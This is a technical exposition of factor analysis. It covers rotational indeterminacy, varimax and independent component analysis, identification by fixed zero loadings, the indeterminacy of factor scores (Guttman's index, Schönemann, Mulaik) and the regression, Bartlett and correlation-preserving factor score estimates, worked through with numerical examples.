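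In a scatter plot with one point per person, two independent normal factors with variance 1 form a round cloud that looks the same at any rotation. If each factor is instead zero for 90% of people, √10 for 5% and −√10 for the other 5%, the variance is still 1, but the plot looks like a cross. About 81% of people are at the origin, 18% lie on one of the two axes and 1% are in the corners. Turning the axes by 45° makes the cross look like an X. The two factors are uncorrelated in both positions, but they are independent only in the first. After the turn, anyone who scores 2.24 on one factor scores either 2.24 or −2.24 on the other.

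The general factor and contrast in the six-test example are the two uncorrelated abilities rotated by 45°. If the abilities were independent and had this distribution, the general factor and the contrast would fit the correlations equally well but would not be independent. A researcher could then use the scores to choose between the two pairs.

Maxwell's theorem guarantees only that some rotation changes the distribution. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem of 1953 shows that if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable that enters both sums is normal. So if no factor is normal, any rotation that mixes factors makes them dependent, and only their order, signs and scale remain arbitrary. The same is true if one factor is normal, but two normal factors can be rotated into each other and stay independent.

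Non-normality without independence is not enough to single out a rotation. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) lets the factors have a flexible distribution and requires only that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. These assumptions determine the model only up to rotation, so the analyst still has to choose a criterion such as varimax.

### Rohe and Zeng's account of varimax

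Textbooks have long reported both that rotation is arbitrary and that rotated factors are easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, explain the second observation by arguing that varimax can estimate the true factors. Their model is

E(A | Z, Y) = ZBYᵀ.

A is the table of data, with n rows (people, or articles) and d columns (tests, or words). Z holds each row's scores on k factors, Y holds k numbers for each column, and B is a k × k matrix that links Z and Y. YBᵀ takes the place of Λ in the common factor model. The entries of A vary independently around their expected values and can be counts or yes/no answers.

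The procedure has three steps:

1. Subtract the row and column means from A, which also centres Z and Y.
2. Compute the first k principal components. Apart from noise, these are the centred factors, rescaled to be uncorrelated with equal variance and then turned by an unknown rotation. This holds whatever the distribution of the factors, so the components span the right space but their axes can point anywhere within it.
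3. Apply varimax to the components to find the axes.

The third step relies on kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean divided by the square of its variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal variable and higher for one with heavier tails. Since the components all have the same variance, the second term of the varimax formula is constant, and varimax simply maximises the sum of fourth powers. (Quartimax would do the same here, although the two criteria disagree about the loadings of the six tests.) Let Oᵢⱼ be the weight of true factor i in candidate factor j, and κᵢ the kurtosis of true factor i. The expected value of the criterion is

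3k + Σᵢ (κᵢ − 3) Σⱼ Oᵢⱼ⁴.

For each true factor the squared weights add up to 1, so their fourth powers add up to at most 1, and reach 1 only if that factor goes entirely into one candidate. If every kurtosis is above 3, the maximum is therefore at the true factors, in any order and with any signs. For two factors the values are:

| Kurtosis of both factors | True axes | Turned by 22.5° | Turned by 45° |
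|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the cross) | 20 | 16.5 | 13 |
| 3 (normal) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.8 (uniform) | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

With light-tailed factors, varimax gives the worst possible rotation. For independent yes/no traits, it works only if each trait is present in fewer than about 21% or more than about 79% of people, which Rohe and Zeng call a "rather strange condition".

Factors that are mostly zero satisfy the kurtosis condition. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable with a finite fourth moment that equals zero with probability above 5/6 but below 1 has a kurtosis above 3. The condition can also hold when the values are only close to zero. If a factor has variance 1 and a kurtosis of at least 3.63, its kurtosis stays above 3 after adding independent noise with variance below .1.

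Principal components normally absorb some unique variance, as in the four-test example. Rohe and Zeng's main theorem assumes that the number of columns grows in proportion to the number of rows, so this error disappears in the limit. This assumption is a reasonable approximation for articles and words, but much less so for a battery of 16 or 46 tests.

### The New York Times articles

Rohe and Zeng applied the procedure to 300,000 *New York Times* articles, recording for each of 102,660 words whether an article contained it. They computed 50 principal components, removed twelve that a few unusual articles dominated, and kept the leading eight, after which there was a gap in the components' sizes. Plotted in pairs, the components showed streaks running out from the centre at various angles, and varimax lined the streaks up with the axes.

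The streaks are good evidence against normally distributed factors, which would have produced round clouds. The plots exaggerate the streaks, though, because each shows a sample of 5,000 articles that favours those far from the centre. The streaks are also weak evidence that the factors are independent. In a standard topic model, for instance, an article's topic shares add up to 1, so they cannot be independent. Rohe and Zeng restore independence by letting article lengths vary more than the standard model does.

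Thurstone used the same kind of plot of loadings to judge whether a simple structure was convincing. Thurstone wrote that if the points filled a circle evenly, the figure "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". Rohe and Zeng interpret this as an informal check for non-normality.

Psychologists also usually apply varimax to loadings, not scores. The theorem covers this case because Y can meet the same conditions as Z, but the assumption is then about tests instead of people. The numbers describing each test must resemble independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. Whether they do depends on how the designers chose the tests, and six tests are far too few to check it.

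For data in which each row or column belongs to a single cluster, Rohe and Zeng omit the centring and rotate components of equal length. For the six tests, this means stretching the contrast's loadings from ±.283 to ±.707 before rotating. Varimax then assigns each test to one factor, and the matrix B gives these factors a correlation of .724. The result is the correlated abilities, whereas ordinary varimax, without the stretching, gives the uncorrelated ones.

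### Weak kurtosis and many factors

Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, work out how many rows varimax needs. They assume that the analyst sees the factor scores exactly, apart from an unknown rotation, and that all k factors have the same kurtosis κ. Varimax then recovers the rotation if n is at least a constant multiple of both

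k log n/(κ − 3)² and k² log² n/(κ − 3).

If κ − 3 halves, the first requirement quadruples and the second doubles. With a fixed kurtosis, n has to grow slightly faster than k². If n stays below the order of k², the rotation that varimax finds is almost certain to be wrong when there are many factors.

This happens because varimax starts to fit individual people. The vector of a typical person's k scores has length about √k, so an axis pointing at that person adds about k²/n to the average fourth power. A true axis adds only κ, so when n is much smaller than k², the false axis has the higher average and varimax selects it. Han and Zhang do not know whether their requirements for weak kurtosis are the best possible, and the constants are unspecified, so the result gives no minimum sample size for a particular study.

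Other work extends the theory to new kinds of data. *On varimax asymptotics in network models and spectral methods for dimensionality reduction* (2024) derives error rates for individual members of a network, and *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) covers data with missing entries.

### Independent component analysis

Researchers in signal processing use the same idea to separate mixed signals, such as the voices of several people recorded by several microphones. In independent component analysis, the recordings are x = Bz, where z contains the independent sources and B contains the strength with which each microphone picks up each source. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) states that if the sources are not normal, the distribution of x determines B up to the order and scale of its columns, but that this fails if two or more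 sources are normal. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, present independent component analysis as factor analysis with non-normal factors.

A common method first transforms the recordings to be uncorrelated with variance 1, so that only a rotation remains unknown. It then searches for the rotation whose outputs are least normally distributed. This works because mixing independent variables generally brings their distributions closer to normal. In the cross example, rotating by 45° lowers the kurtosis from 10 to 6.5. Varimax is one such method, and others also work for light-tailed sources.

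Independent component analysis typically assumes little or no noise and as many recordings as sources. Ability tests have unique variances and far fewer factors than tests, so the method does not carry over directly. The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because if people's verbal and spatial abilities really correlate .72, a method that requires independent factors cannot recover them.

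An analyst can partly check these assumptions against the data. If the two uncorrelated abilities each had a kurtosis of 10 and the remainders were normal and independent of them, each of the six tests would have a kurtosis of about 4.7, which a large sample would reveal. The analyst can also check whether the estimated factors still depend on each other, for example because people who are extreme on one tend to be extreme on another. If all the scores look jointly normal, this approach cannot single out a rotation.

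### Zeros fixed in advance

The other approach works with normal factors and needs only the correlations. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides in advance which loadings are zero, usually from knowledge of what each test requires.

Anderson and Rubin show that, once Σ has determined ΛΦΛᵀ, m − 1 required zeros in a column of Λ are enough to fix that column, apart from its scale, if the rows of Λ that contain them have rank m − 1. Call these rows Λ₀. Any alternative column is Λt for some weights t, and it must have the same zeros, so Λ₀t = 0. Since Λ₀ has rank m − 1, all solutions are multiples of a single one. The weights that give the original column are a solution, so the alternative column is a multiple of the original.

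For the six tests, the criterion requires one zero loading per factor. Suppose the analyst fixes test 1's loading on spatial ability and test 4's loading on verbal ability at zero, and lets the abilities correlate. The only solution is then the one whose factors are the correlated verbal and spatial abilities, and the other four zeros appear without being required. Only those four could have turned out nonzero, because some rotation was bound to produce the two required zeros. If test 3 also drew on spatial ability, for example, a model with all six zeros would not reproduce the correlations.

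Although the data can rule out a pattern of zeros, passing this test does not make a pattern correct, because two patterns that contradict each other can both pass. For example, another analyst might require uncorrelated factors and only three zeros, for the verbal tests on the second factor. The result is one of the lopsided solutions, and it also fits perfectly.

### Which patterns of zeros are enough

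Sturma and colleagues study which patterns determine the loadings when the factors are uncorrelated. In one of their examples, tests 1 and 3 load only on the first of two factors, test 2 loads only on the second, and tests 4 and 5 load on both. Tests 1, 3 and 4 share only the first factor, so the formula for three tests and one factor applies:

λ₁₁² = σ₁₃σ₁₄/σ₃₄,

where σ₁₃ is the covariance of tests 1 and 3. The other loadings on the first factor follow by division. After subtracting what the first factor contributes to the covariance of tests 4 and 5, the analyst can solve for the second factor in the same way from tests 2, 4 and 5.

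Their matching criterion generalises this method of solving for one factor at a time. For each factor, the analyst looks for a test that loads on it and on no other unsolved factor, together with two separate groups of other tests, equal in size. It must be possible to pair the tests in one group with those in the other so that each pair shares a different unsolved factor, but impossible to do so once the chosen test is added to both groups. The possible pairing makes a determinant of covariances nonzero, and the impossibility of the larger pairing makes a larger determinant zero, which leaves an equation for the chosen test's loading on the factor. Anderson and Rubin's condition for the unique variances uses the same kind of determinants, but always involves all m factors.

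Sturma and colleagues counted how many patterns each criterion certifies. The smaller count covers only patterns whose rows and columns one can rearrange so that all entries above the diagonal are zero. The larger count also covers other patterns, and the extended version of the matching criterion certifies some of those:

| | Up to 7 tests and 3 factors | Up to 9 tests and 4 factors |
|---|---|---|
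| All patterns in the count | 562 | 64,166 |
| Patterns that allow this rearrangement | 562 | 46,260 |
| Certified by Anderson and Rubin's criterion | 150 | 16,104 |
| Certified by the matching criterion | 172 | 20,951 |
| Certified by the extended matching criterion | 172 | 21,568 |
| Loadings actually determined | 174 | – |

The extended criterion also applies Bekker and ten Berge's result to subsets of the tests. In the smaller set, the matching criterion misses only two patterns. But 388 of the 562 patterns leave some loadings undetermined even if the analyst knows where every zero is. The results hold only for "almost all" values of the nonzero loadings and assume the positions of the zeros.

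Models for right-or-wrong answers also have rotational indeterminacy. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for resolving it, again up to the order and sign of the factors.

### Zeros in unknown places

Thurstone assumed that some loadings are zero without knowing which ones. Anderson and Rubin report conditions by Reiersol under which this assumption is enough to determine the rotation. With two factors, the analyst can plot each test using its two loadings as coordinates. Tests that depend on the same single factor lie on one line through the origin, whichever rotation the analyst starts from. If exactly two such lines contain two or more tests each, they determine the factors. The six tests meet this condition, with three tests on each line. Adding two tests that depend equally on both abilities would create a third line,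 and so three possible pairs of factors. The analyst could then settle on one pair only by also preferring the pair that gives the most zeros.

Liu and colleagues prove a related result for their criterion, the sum of |λᵢⱼ|ᵖ with 0 < p ≤ 1. If every test loads on at most one factor, only the true loadings minimize this sum, apart from changes in the order and signs of the factors. They also give conditions under which the rotated estimates converge to the true loadings as the sample grows. Neither result requires normally distributed factors.

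Liu and colleagues give an example in which an exponent of .5 recovers a pattern that an exponent of 1 misses. Of the seven tests, four load on only one of the two uncorrelated factors and three load on both. At an exponent of 1, turning the second factor slightly towards the first lowers the first-factor loadings of the three complex tests by a total of 1.55 per radian. It raises the loadings of the two tests that should have zero loadings on that factor by only 1.31, so the criterion improves as the solution gets worse. At an exponent of .5, the penalty rises so steeply near zero that the zero loadings stay at zero.

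Sampling error also makes zero loadings harder to recover. Hirose and Yamamoto (2012), in *Sparse estimation via non-concave penalized likelihood in factor analysis model*, simulated 50 people taking six tests, each with a loading of .82 on one factor and zero on the other. After rotation with an exponent of 1, only one of the six zero loadings was estimated as exactly zero, and the other five were between .07 and .12. Hirose and Yamamoto instead penalise nonzero loadings while fitting the model, which produces more zeros but a somewhat worse fit. A penalty proportional to the size of the loadings never recovered the true pattern, however strong they made it. A penalty that levels off for large loadings recovered it over a range of strengths, but an analyst with real data would have to choose the strength without knowing the true pattern.

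An analyst can test a pattern found in this way by holding its zero loadings at zero and fitting the model to data from new people. Testing it on the same people is too lenient, because their scores suggested the pattern. Even if a correct pattern determines the loadings, the factors' order and signs remain arbitrary, and a person's scores on a limited number of tests do not determine that person's factor scores.

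## Why factor scores are not determined even when the loadings are

In 1928 the Harvard mathematician Edwin Wilson reviewed Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man* and pointed out that many different variables could serve as g, which began a long argument with Spearman. Peeters credits Wilson with the simplest way to see the problem, which is to count. With p tests and m factors, each person has p known test scores and p + m unknown values, one for each factor and one for each remainder. In the example with four tests and one factor, a person's scores give four equations in five unknowns:

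x₁ = .8f + e₁

x₂ = .6f + e₂

x₃ = .5f + e₃

x₄ = .4f + e₄

Any value of f solves these equations, because the remainders can make up the difference.

The model also requires that, across the whole population, the factor has a variance of 1 and the factor and the remainders are all uncorrelated. These requirements are few compared with the number of people. In a population of 1,000, the test scores give 4,000 equations in 5,000 unknowns, which leaves one free number per person. The population requirements are all met if the factor has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and the right covariance with each of the four tests. These six conditions leave 994 quantities free.

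### The part of a factor that the tests predict

The tests do carry information about the factor. Let f̂ be the best linear prediction of the factor, meaning the weighted sum of the test scores with the smallest average squared error. We can find the weights without knowing anyone's factor score, because they depend only on the correlations between the tests and on each test's covariance with the factor, which for a single factor is the test's loading.

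The prediction error f − f̂ must be uncorrelated with every test, or else a change in the weights would improve the prediction. So f̂ must have the same covariance with each test as the factor does, λᵢ. If bᵢ is the weight of test i and ψᵢ = 1 − λᵢ² its unique variance, this means

λᵢc + ψᵢbᵢ = λᵢ, where c = Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ.

Solving for the weight gives bᵢ = (1 − c)λᵢ/ψᵢ. Multiplying by λᵢ and adding up over the tests gives

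c = (1 − c)S, where S = Σᵢ λᵢ²/(1 − λᵢ²),

so c = S/(1 + S). This number c is the covariance of f̂ with the factor, and it is also the variance of f̂. The squared correlation between them is therefore c²/c = c. Factor analysts call this squared multiple correlation the determinacy of the factor:

ρ² = S/(1 + S).

For the four tests the numbers are:

| Test | Loading | λ²/(1 − λ²) | Weight in f̂ |
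|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .8 | 1.778 | .575 |
| 2 | .6 | .563 | .243 |
| 3 | .5 | .333 | .173 |
| 4 | .4 | .190 | .123 |

The third column adds up to S = 2.864, so ρ² = 2.864/3.864 = .741. The tests predict about 74% of the factor's variance and leave 26% unexplained.

Wilson and Worcester (1939), in *Note on Factor Analysis*, also describe g as having two parts. One is proportional to the "team test", the weighted sum of tests that correlates most highly with g, and the other is unknown.

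### Completing the factor with a coin toss

Since f̂ has a variance of only .741, it needs an extra part to become a factor:

f = f̂ + u.

The extra part u can be any variable that has a mean of 0 and a variance of .259 and is uncorrelated with every test. For example, it could come from tossing a coin for each person and assigning .509 for heads and −.509 for tails.

To check that the result is a factor, define each remainder as eᵢ = xᵢ − λᵢf and go through the model's requirements:

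- The variance of f is .741 + .259 = 1, because f̂ and u are uncorrelated.
- The covariance of f with test i is λᵢ, because f̂ already has this covariance and u adds nothing to it.
- The covariance of eᵢ with f is λᵢ − λᵢ × 1 = 0.
- The covariance of eᵢ with eⱼ is λᵢλⱼ − λᵢλⱼ − λᵢλⱼ + λᵢλⱼ = 0 for two different tests, and the variance of eᵢ is 1 − λᵢ², as it should be.

Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on all four tests has an f̂ of 1.11. If the coin lands heads, this person's factor score is 1.62, and if it lands tails, the score is .60. The remainder on test 1 is 1 − .8 × 1.62 = −.30 with heads and 1 − .8 × .60 = .52 with tails. Either way, .8 times the factor score plus the remainder equals the observed score of 1. A second round of tosses would give another variable that meets every requirement, which we will call another version of the factor.

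The recipe also produces every possible version. If f satisfies the model, then f − f̂ is uncorrelated with the tests because f̂ is the best linear prediction, so f has the form f̂ + u. The mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio split g into these two parts in the 1930s and constructed different versions of it. Louis Guttman, an American social scientist, proved the result in 1955 for any number of factors, correlated or not. Johnson explains that Guttman's theorem requires only that the factors are uncorrelated with the remainders and that no remainder is a weighted sum of the others. So models that allow some remainders to correlate, as many modern ones do, have the same indeterminacy.

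Johnson stresses how much all the versions have in common. The four tests, the factor and the four remainders make nine variables with 36 correlations between them. Six of these are between tests, and 30 involve an unobserved variable. All 36 correlations and the loadings are the same in every version. Rotation, by contrast, changes the loadings. Rotated factors are also weighted combinations of the original factors, whereas two versions of a single factor are generally not combinations of the same hidden variables.

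### Why the predictable part is not a factor

Declaring f̂ itself to be the factor does not avoid the arbitrary part, because no weighted sum of the tests can be a factor, as proved in the four-test example. If f̂ replaces the factor and the loadings stay the same, the remainder of test 1 has a covariance of .8 × .259 = .21 with f̂, and the remainders of tests 1 and 2 correlate −.38. The model requires both values to be zero. The covariance between the two remainders is −λ₁λ₂(1 − ρ²), which is zero only if the tests predict the factor perfectly.

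Although f̂ is the best prediction of every version of the factor, it is not itself a version, and rescaling it to a variance of 1 does not make it one. Dividing f̂ by .861 gives it that variance but also raises its covariances with the tests to .93, .70, .58 and .46. The first two tests correlate .48, but the product of their loadings would then be .65, so their remainders would correlate −.63. Peeters concludes that f̂ reproduces the test scores only by violating the model's assumptions about the factor and the remainders.

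### Whether stricter assumptions remove the freedom

Under the assumptions so far, u could have any distribution. For the four-test example, Johnson compares a normal distribution with a strongly skewed one that has a long right tail. With the skewed distribution, a small group of people has an exceptionally high amount of the ability and no comparable group has exceptionally little. A psychologist might well care about this difference, although it is smaller in the whole factor than in u. If f̂ is symmetric, the skewness of the whole factor is only about .37, compared with 2.8 for u.

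An analyst can exclude the skewed version by requiring the factor to be normally distributed, as Peeters's formulation of the model does. Infinitely many versions of the factor remain, because u can be any normal variable that has the right variance and is independent of the tests.

Methods that use non-normal factors to fix the rotation do not determine the factor scores either. Suppose the analyst specifies the complete joint distribution of the factors and the tests, including full independence of the factors and the remainders. The analyst then draws new factor values for each person at random from the distribution of the factors given that person's test scores. The new factors have exactly the same joint distribution with the tests as the old ones, so they satisfy any requirement on that distribution. But they are different variables, unless the test scores leave only one possible value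 for each factor. Non-normality can reduce the uncertainty, because a nonlinear function of the scores may then predict a factor better than any weighted sum, and in that case ρ² understates how well the factor can be predicted from the tests.

Factor scores are also indeterminate in confirmatory factor analysis, because the construction takes the loadings as given, whether they came from a rotation or from zeros fixed in advance. Peeters lists the belief that only exploratory analysis has this problem as a common misunderstanding. Another is that researchers who never compute factor scores can ignore it. It still affects them because they usually interpret a factor by its loadings, and very different variables can have the same loadings.

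### Guttman's index

Guttman measured the problem by the lowest possible correlation between two versions. Take f = f̂ + u and f′ = f̂ + u′. Since both have variance 1 and neither u nor u′ correlates with f̂, their correlation is

ρ² + cov(u, u′).

Two variables with variance 1 − ρ² cannot have a covariance below −(1 − ρ²), and they reach this limit when u′ = −u. The lowest possible correlation is therefore

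ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1.

In the four-test example, this is 2 × .741 − 1 = .482. Reversing the coin, so that everyone who had .509 added now has it subtracted and vice versa, gives two versions with this correlation. As Johnson notes, one version predicts only .482² = 23% of the variance of the other. If both are normally distributed, about 34% of people are above average on one and below average on the other.

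Two versions of the factor can be uncorrelated when ρ² is .5 and negatively correlated when it is lower. With one factor, ρ² = .5 means that S = 1. Ward's *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* gives the example of two equally good measures that correlate 1/3. Each has a squared loading of 1/3 and adds (1/3)/(2/3) = ½ to S, so S = 1. One researcher could then pick a version of the factor that is uncorrelated with another researcher's version, and both would fit the same loadings and test scores.

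Ward's main result relates the index to reliability. If all the tests have equal loadings, ρ² equals the reliability of the total score (coefficient alpha). Reliabilities of .90, .80 and .70 therefore give indices of .80, .60 and .40. The index falls twice as fast as the reliability, so a test that seems adequate by ordinary standards may still allow quite different versions of its factor.

Negative values of the index can realistically occur when few tests measure a factor, or when all the tests measure it weakly. Johnson suggests that they may be frequent in practice, because many correlations in the literature on intelligence lie between .3 and .6. If the multiple correlation ρ were in that range, the index would lie between −.82 and −.28, but a factor's multiple correlation with a whole battery is usually much higher than the correlations between the tests. The four tests correlate only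 .20 to .48 with each other, but their multiple correlation with the factor is .86.

Factor scores are well determined in Spearman's own data. Loadings of .96 for classics, .88 for French, .80 for English, .75 for maths, .67 for pitch and .65 for music reproduce all the correlations to within about .06. They give ρ² = .95 and an index of .90. However, more than half of S comes from classics, and a sample of 22 boys is too small to establish such a high loading. If the classics loading were .90, the index would be .85.

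A second-order g is less well determined. Treating the four primary factors from Browne's 24 psychological tests as if they were tests gives S = 3.77, ρ² = .79 and an index of .58. These values are upper limits, because people's scores on the primary factors are unknown and the 24 tests cannot predict g better than those scores would.

### The cone of possible factors

Peeters illustrates the index geometrically, drawing each variable as an arrow whose length is the variable's standard deviation. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the two variables. In the four-test example, f̂ has a length of .861. The arrow u, with a length of .509, starts at the tip of f̂ and is at a right angle to it. The factor is the arrow from the start of f̂ to the end of u, and it has a length of 1. When u swings around f̂, the factor traces out a cone.

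The angle between f̂ and any version of the factor is 31°, because its cosine is .861. Two versions on opposite sides of the cone are 61° apart, and the cosine of that angle is Guttman's index, .48. At ρ² = .5 these angles are 45° and 90°. As ρ² approaches 1, the cone narrows to a single line. If the sign of the factor has not been fixed, a second cone points the other way.

No version of the factor on the cone is more central than the others, because a compromise between them would have to lie along f̂, and no variable in that direction meets the requirements. Johnson draws the same conclusion from the index, since every version has an opposite with which it correlates only 2ρ² − 1. A three-dimensional drawing also shows only some of the possible versions, because u can only move around a circle in it. In the population of 1,000 people, u can point in any direction within a space of 995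 dimensions.

The angles describe agreement over the whole population, and versions can differ much more for an individual. If u is normal and independent of the tests, 95% of people have a value within 1.00 of zero. Johnson proposes using Chebyshev's inequality, which doesn't require assuming a particular shape. It guarantees that at least 95% of the values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean, or 2.27 here. Neither bound limits the value for a particular person. One can choose anybody among the 1,000 people and construct a version in which that person accounts for nearly all the variance of u and scores about 16 standard deviations above the predicted value. Nobody would propose such a variable as a human ability, but its loadings and correlations are exactly right, so excluding it requires a further assumption.

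### Several factors

With more than one factor, the best linear predictions are f̂ = ΦΛᵀΣ⁻¹x. The extra parts must be uncorrelated with the tests and have the covariance matrix

C = Φ − ΦΛᵀΣ⁻¹ΛΦ = (Φ⁻¹ + ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹.

Steiger constructs scores for uncorrelated factors by taking any m uncorrelated variables with variance 1 that are also uncorrelated with the tests, multiplying them by a matrix square root of C, and adding the result to f̂. The same method works for correlated factors. The determinacy of each factor is 1 minus the corresponding diagonal entry of C.

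For the battery of three verbal and three spatial tests, the results depend on the rotation:

| Factor | ρ² | Guttman's index |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | .877 | .754 |
| Contrast | .533 | .067 |
| Uncorrelated verbal or spatial ability | .705 | .411 |
| Correlated verbal or spatial ability | .830 | .660 |

Two versions of the contrast can be almost unrelated, while versions of the general factor must be fairly similar. This is not an argument for the general factor, because in this example the two values of ρ² add up to 1.41 for any pair of uncorrelated factors. An orthogonal rotation therefore only moves the indeterminacy from one factor to the other. The correlated abilities are better determined because they overlap, and each consists mostly of the combination that all six tests measure.

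### Schönemann's minimum average correlation

In 1971 the psychologist Peter Schönemann looked at all the hidden variables together, the remainders as well as the factors. Schönemann asked how low the correlation between corresponding variables in two versions could be on average, when the factors are uncorrelated. Ward reports the answer for a single factor, (p − 1)/(p + 1). For m factors the formula is

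(p − m)/(p + m).

Scaling the remainders to variance 1 as well gives p + m uncorrelated hidden variables. The tests determine p dimensions of the space these variables span, so any two versions of the variables must agree on those. On the other m dimensions, the two versions can be exact opposites. The correlations between corresponding variables then add up to p − m, so their average is (p − m)/(p + m).

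For the four tests the average is 3/5 = .60, which the five hidden variables share out very unevenly:

| Hidden variable | ρ² | Lowest correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | .741 | .482 |
| Remainder of test 1 | .540 | .080 |
| Remainder of test 2 | .854 | .709 |
| Remainder of test 3 | .914 | .827 |
| Remainder of test 4 | .951 | .901 |

Because Test 1 has the highest loading, it is the most informative about the factor, but its remainder is also the hardest to separate from the factor. Schönemann's formula for the average does not include the loadings, so the average would still be .60 if all four loadings were .9. The index for the factor would rise to .89, and the value for each remainder would be .53. Higher loadings shift the indeterminacy from the factor to the remainders. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well a battery determines its factor, and Guttman's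 index for the factor alone is more useful.

Roderick McDonald found a mistake in one of Schönemann's proofs. In *Erratum*, Schönemann (1973) concedes that the theorem covers only versions whose hidden variables are linear combinations of each other, and adds that any others would make the indeterminacy worse. Other versions do exist, such as two that use separate rounds of coin tosses. But they cannot lower the minimum, because any two versions agree on p dimensions and at worst are opposites on the remaining m.

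### Versions chosen at random

Guttman's index describes the worst case, and Stanley Mulaik, another psychometrician, worked out the average case in 1976. If θ is the angle between the extra parts of two versions, the versions correlate

ρ² + (1 − ρ²) cos θ.

When all directions for the extra parts are equally likely, cos θ averages zero, so the average correlation between two versions is ρ². For the four tests that is .741, compared with .482 in the worst case. With many people, hardly any random pair comes close to the worst case. In the population of 1,000, cos θ has a standard deviation of about .03, and nearly all pairs correlate within .02 of .741. Even at that correlation, if the two versions are normally distributed, about 23% of people are above average on one and below on the other.

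The calculation is correct, but nothing in the model justifies treating all directions as equally likely. A psychologist who asks whether g is mental speed or working memory capacity has not picked those two candidates at random. If both satisfied the model, they could correlate anywhere from .482 to 1. Mulaik's result shows that opposite versions are a tiny minority of the mathematical possibilities, but not how likely they are among the variables psychologists might propose.

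### Tests with no unique variance

In a model with one factor, however, the factor scores are determined if a test has no unique variance, because that test is a multiple of the factor. In the formula for S, a loading of 1 makes λ²/(1 − λ²) infinite, so ρ² = 1 and u is zero. Suppose test 1 correlates .8 with each of tests 2 and 3, which correlate .64 with each other. The squared loading of test 1 is .8 × .8/.64 = 1, so the factor is test 1 itself. A loading very close to 1 nearly determines the factor. If the loading of test 1 in the four-test example were .99 instead of .8, ρ² would be .98 and the index .96.

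With two factors, one test without unique variance is not enough to determine the factor scores. If such a test has loadings of .8 and .6 on two uncorrelated factors, its score equals .8f₁ + .6f₂, but the combination .6f₁ − .8f₂ remains undetermined. Each factor is a weighted sum of both combinations, so neither factor is determined. A second test without unique variance would determine both, as long as its loadings were not proportional to those of the first.

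The exception is of little use to psychologists. A test without unique variance would have to be perfectly reliable and measure nothing except the common factors. Unique variance is sometimes estimated as exactly zero, but this often means that the sample is small or that the model has too many factors. If such an estimate were correct in a one-factor model, the factor would be identical to a single test, and the analyst could have used that test without factor analysis.

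An analyst also cannot create a suitable test by combining existing ones. Wilson and Worcester considered adding the team test to a battery. They objected that this would enlarge the known part of g and shrink the unknown part, which "does not make sense", because the team test contains no new information. In the four-test example, adding the team test is also inconsistent with the model. The team test correlates .93 with test 1 and .70 with test 2, which correlate .48 with each other, so its squared loading would have to be about 1.35 and its unique variance about −.35, which is a Heywood case.

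## Estimated factor scores and their correlations with outside variables

Statistical programs produce a "factor score" for every person, but Oklahoma State University's *How are factor score estimates computed?* explains that these numbers only approximate the factors. SPSS offers three types, while SAS reports only one. All are weighted sums of the test scores, so none can satisfy the factor model.

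### Three types of score

The most common type is the regression score, proposed by Thurstone in 1935, which is the best linear prediction f̂ from the previous section. The main alternatives are Bartlett's score from 1937 and the correlation-preserving score, whose general formula Beauducel, Hilger and Weide (2023), in *Bias of determinacy coefficients in confirmatory factor analysis based on categorical variables*, give along with that of the regression score:

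- Regression: ΦΛᵀΣ⁻¹x
- Bartlett: (ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹ΛᵀΨ⁻¹x
- Correlation-preserving: Φ^(1/2)(ΛᵀΣ⁻¹Λ)^(−1/2)ΛᵀΣ⁻¹x

The regression score correlates as highly with the factor as any weighted sum of the test scores can. Bartlett's method minimizes the sum of a person's squared residuals, each divided by the unique variance of its test. Correlation-preserving scores have the same variances and correlations with one another as the factors. If the factors are uncorrelated, these scores are the same as the Anderson–Rubin scores in SPSS.

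With a single factor, the three types differ only in scale. Suppose someone scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 on the four tests with loadings of .8, .6, .5 and .4:

| Score | Formula for one factor | This person's score | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | f̂ | 1.27 | .74 | .26 |
| Correlation-preserving | f̂/ρ | 1.47 | 1.00 | .28 |
| Bartlett | f̂/ρ² | 1.71 | 1.35 | .35 |

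All three scores put people in the same order and correlate .86 with the factor. The regression score has the smallest error because it pulls everyone towards the mean. If the factor and the remainders are normally distributed, people with a factor score of 1.5 get an average regression score of 1.11. Their Bartlett scores average 1.5 but vary more.

The types differ in more than scale when there are several factors. For the battery of three verbal and three spatial tests, with two uncorrelated abilities, the results are:

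| Score | Correlation between verbal and spatial scores | Correlation with the intended factor | Correlation with the other factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | .24 | .84 | .20 |
| Correlation-preserving | 0 | .83 | .10 |
| Bartlett | −.24 | .81 | 0 |

The regression scores for two abilities that the model defines as uncorrelated would correlate positively, and the Bartlett scores would correlate negatively. No type of score has all three desirable properties here. Beauducel (2015), in *A Schmid-Leiman based transformation resulting in perfect inter-correlations*, gives conditions under which the three types correlate perfectly for each factor, so that one set of scores has the advantages of all three.

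Regression scores can also mislead when researchers compare groups. *Are Factor Scores Measurement Invariant?* shows that they can depend on a person's group even if the tests work identically in every group, because the amount of shrinkage depends on how much the factor varies within the group. If the factor's variance were .5 instead of 1 in another group with the same mean, the person in the example would get a regression score of 1.01 there instead of 1.27, with the same test results. The Bartlett score would still be 1.71.

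### Sum scores

Many researchers just add up the tests that load on a factor. In the four-test example, the sum correlates .82 with the factor, not much less than the .86 for the weighted scores, and it correlates .95 with those scores. But people with the same sum can have very different regression scores. Someone with the scores −1, 0, 1 and 2 has the same total as the person above but a regression score of −.16, because the high scores are on the tests with the lowest loadings.

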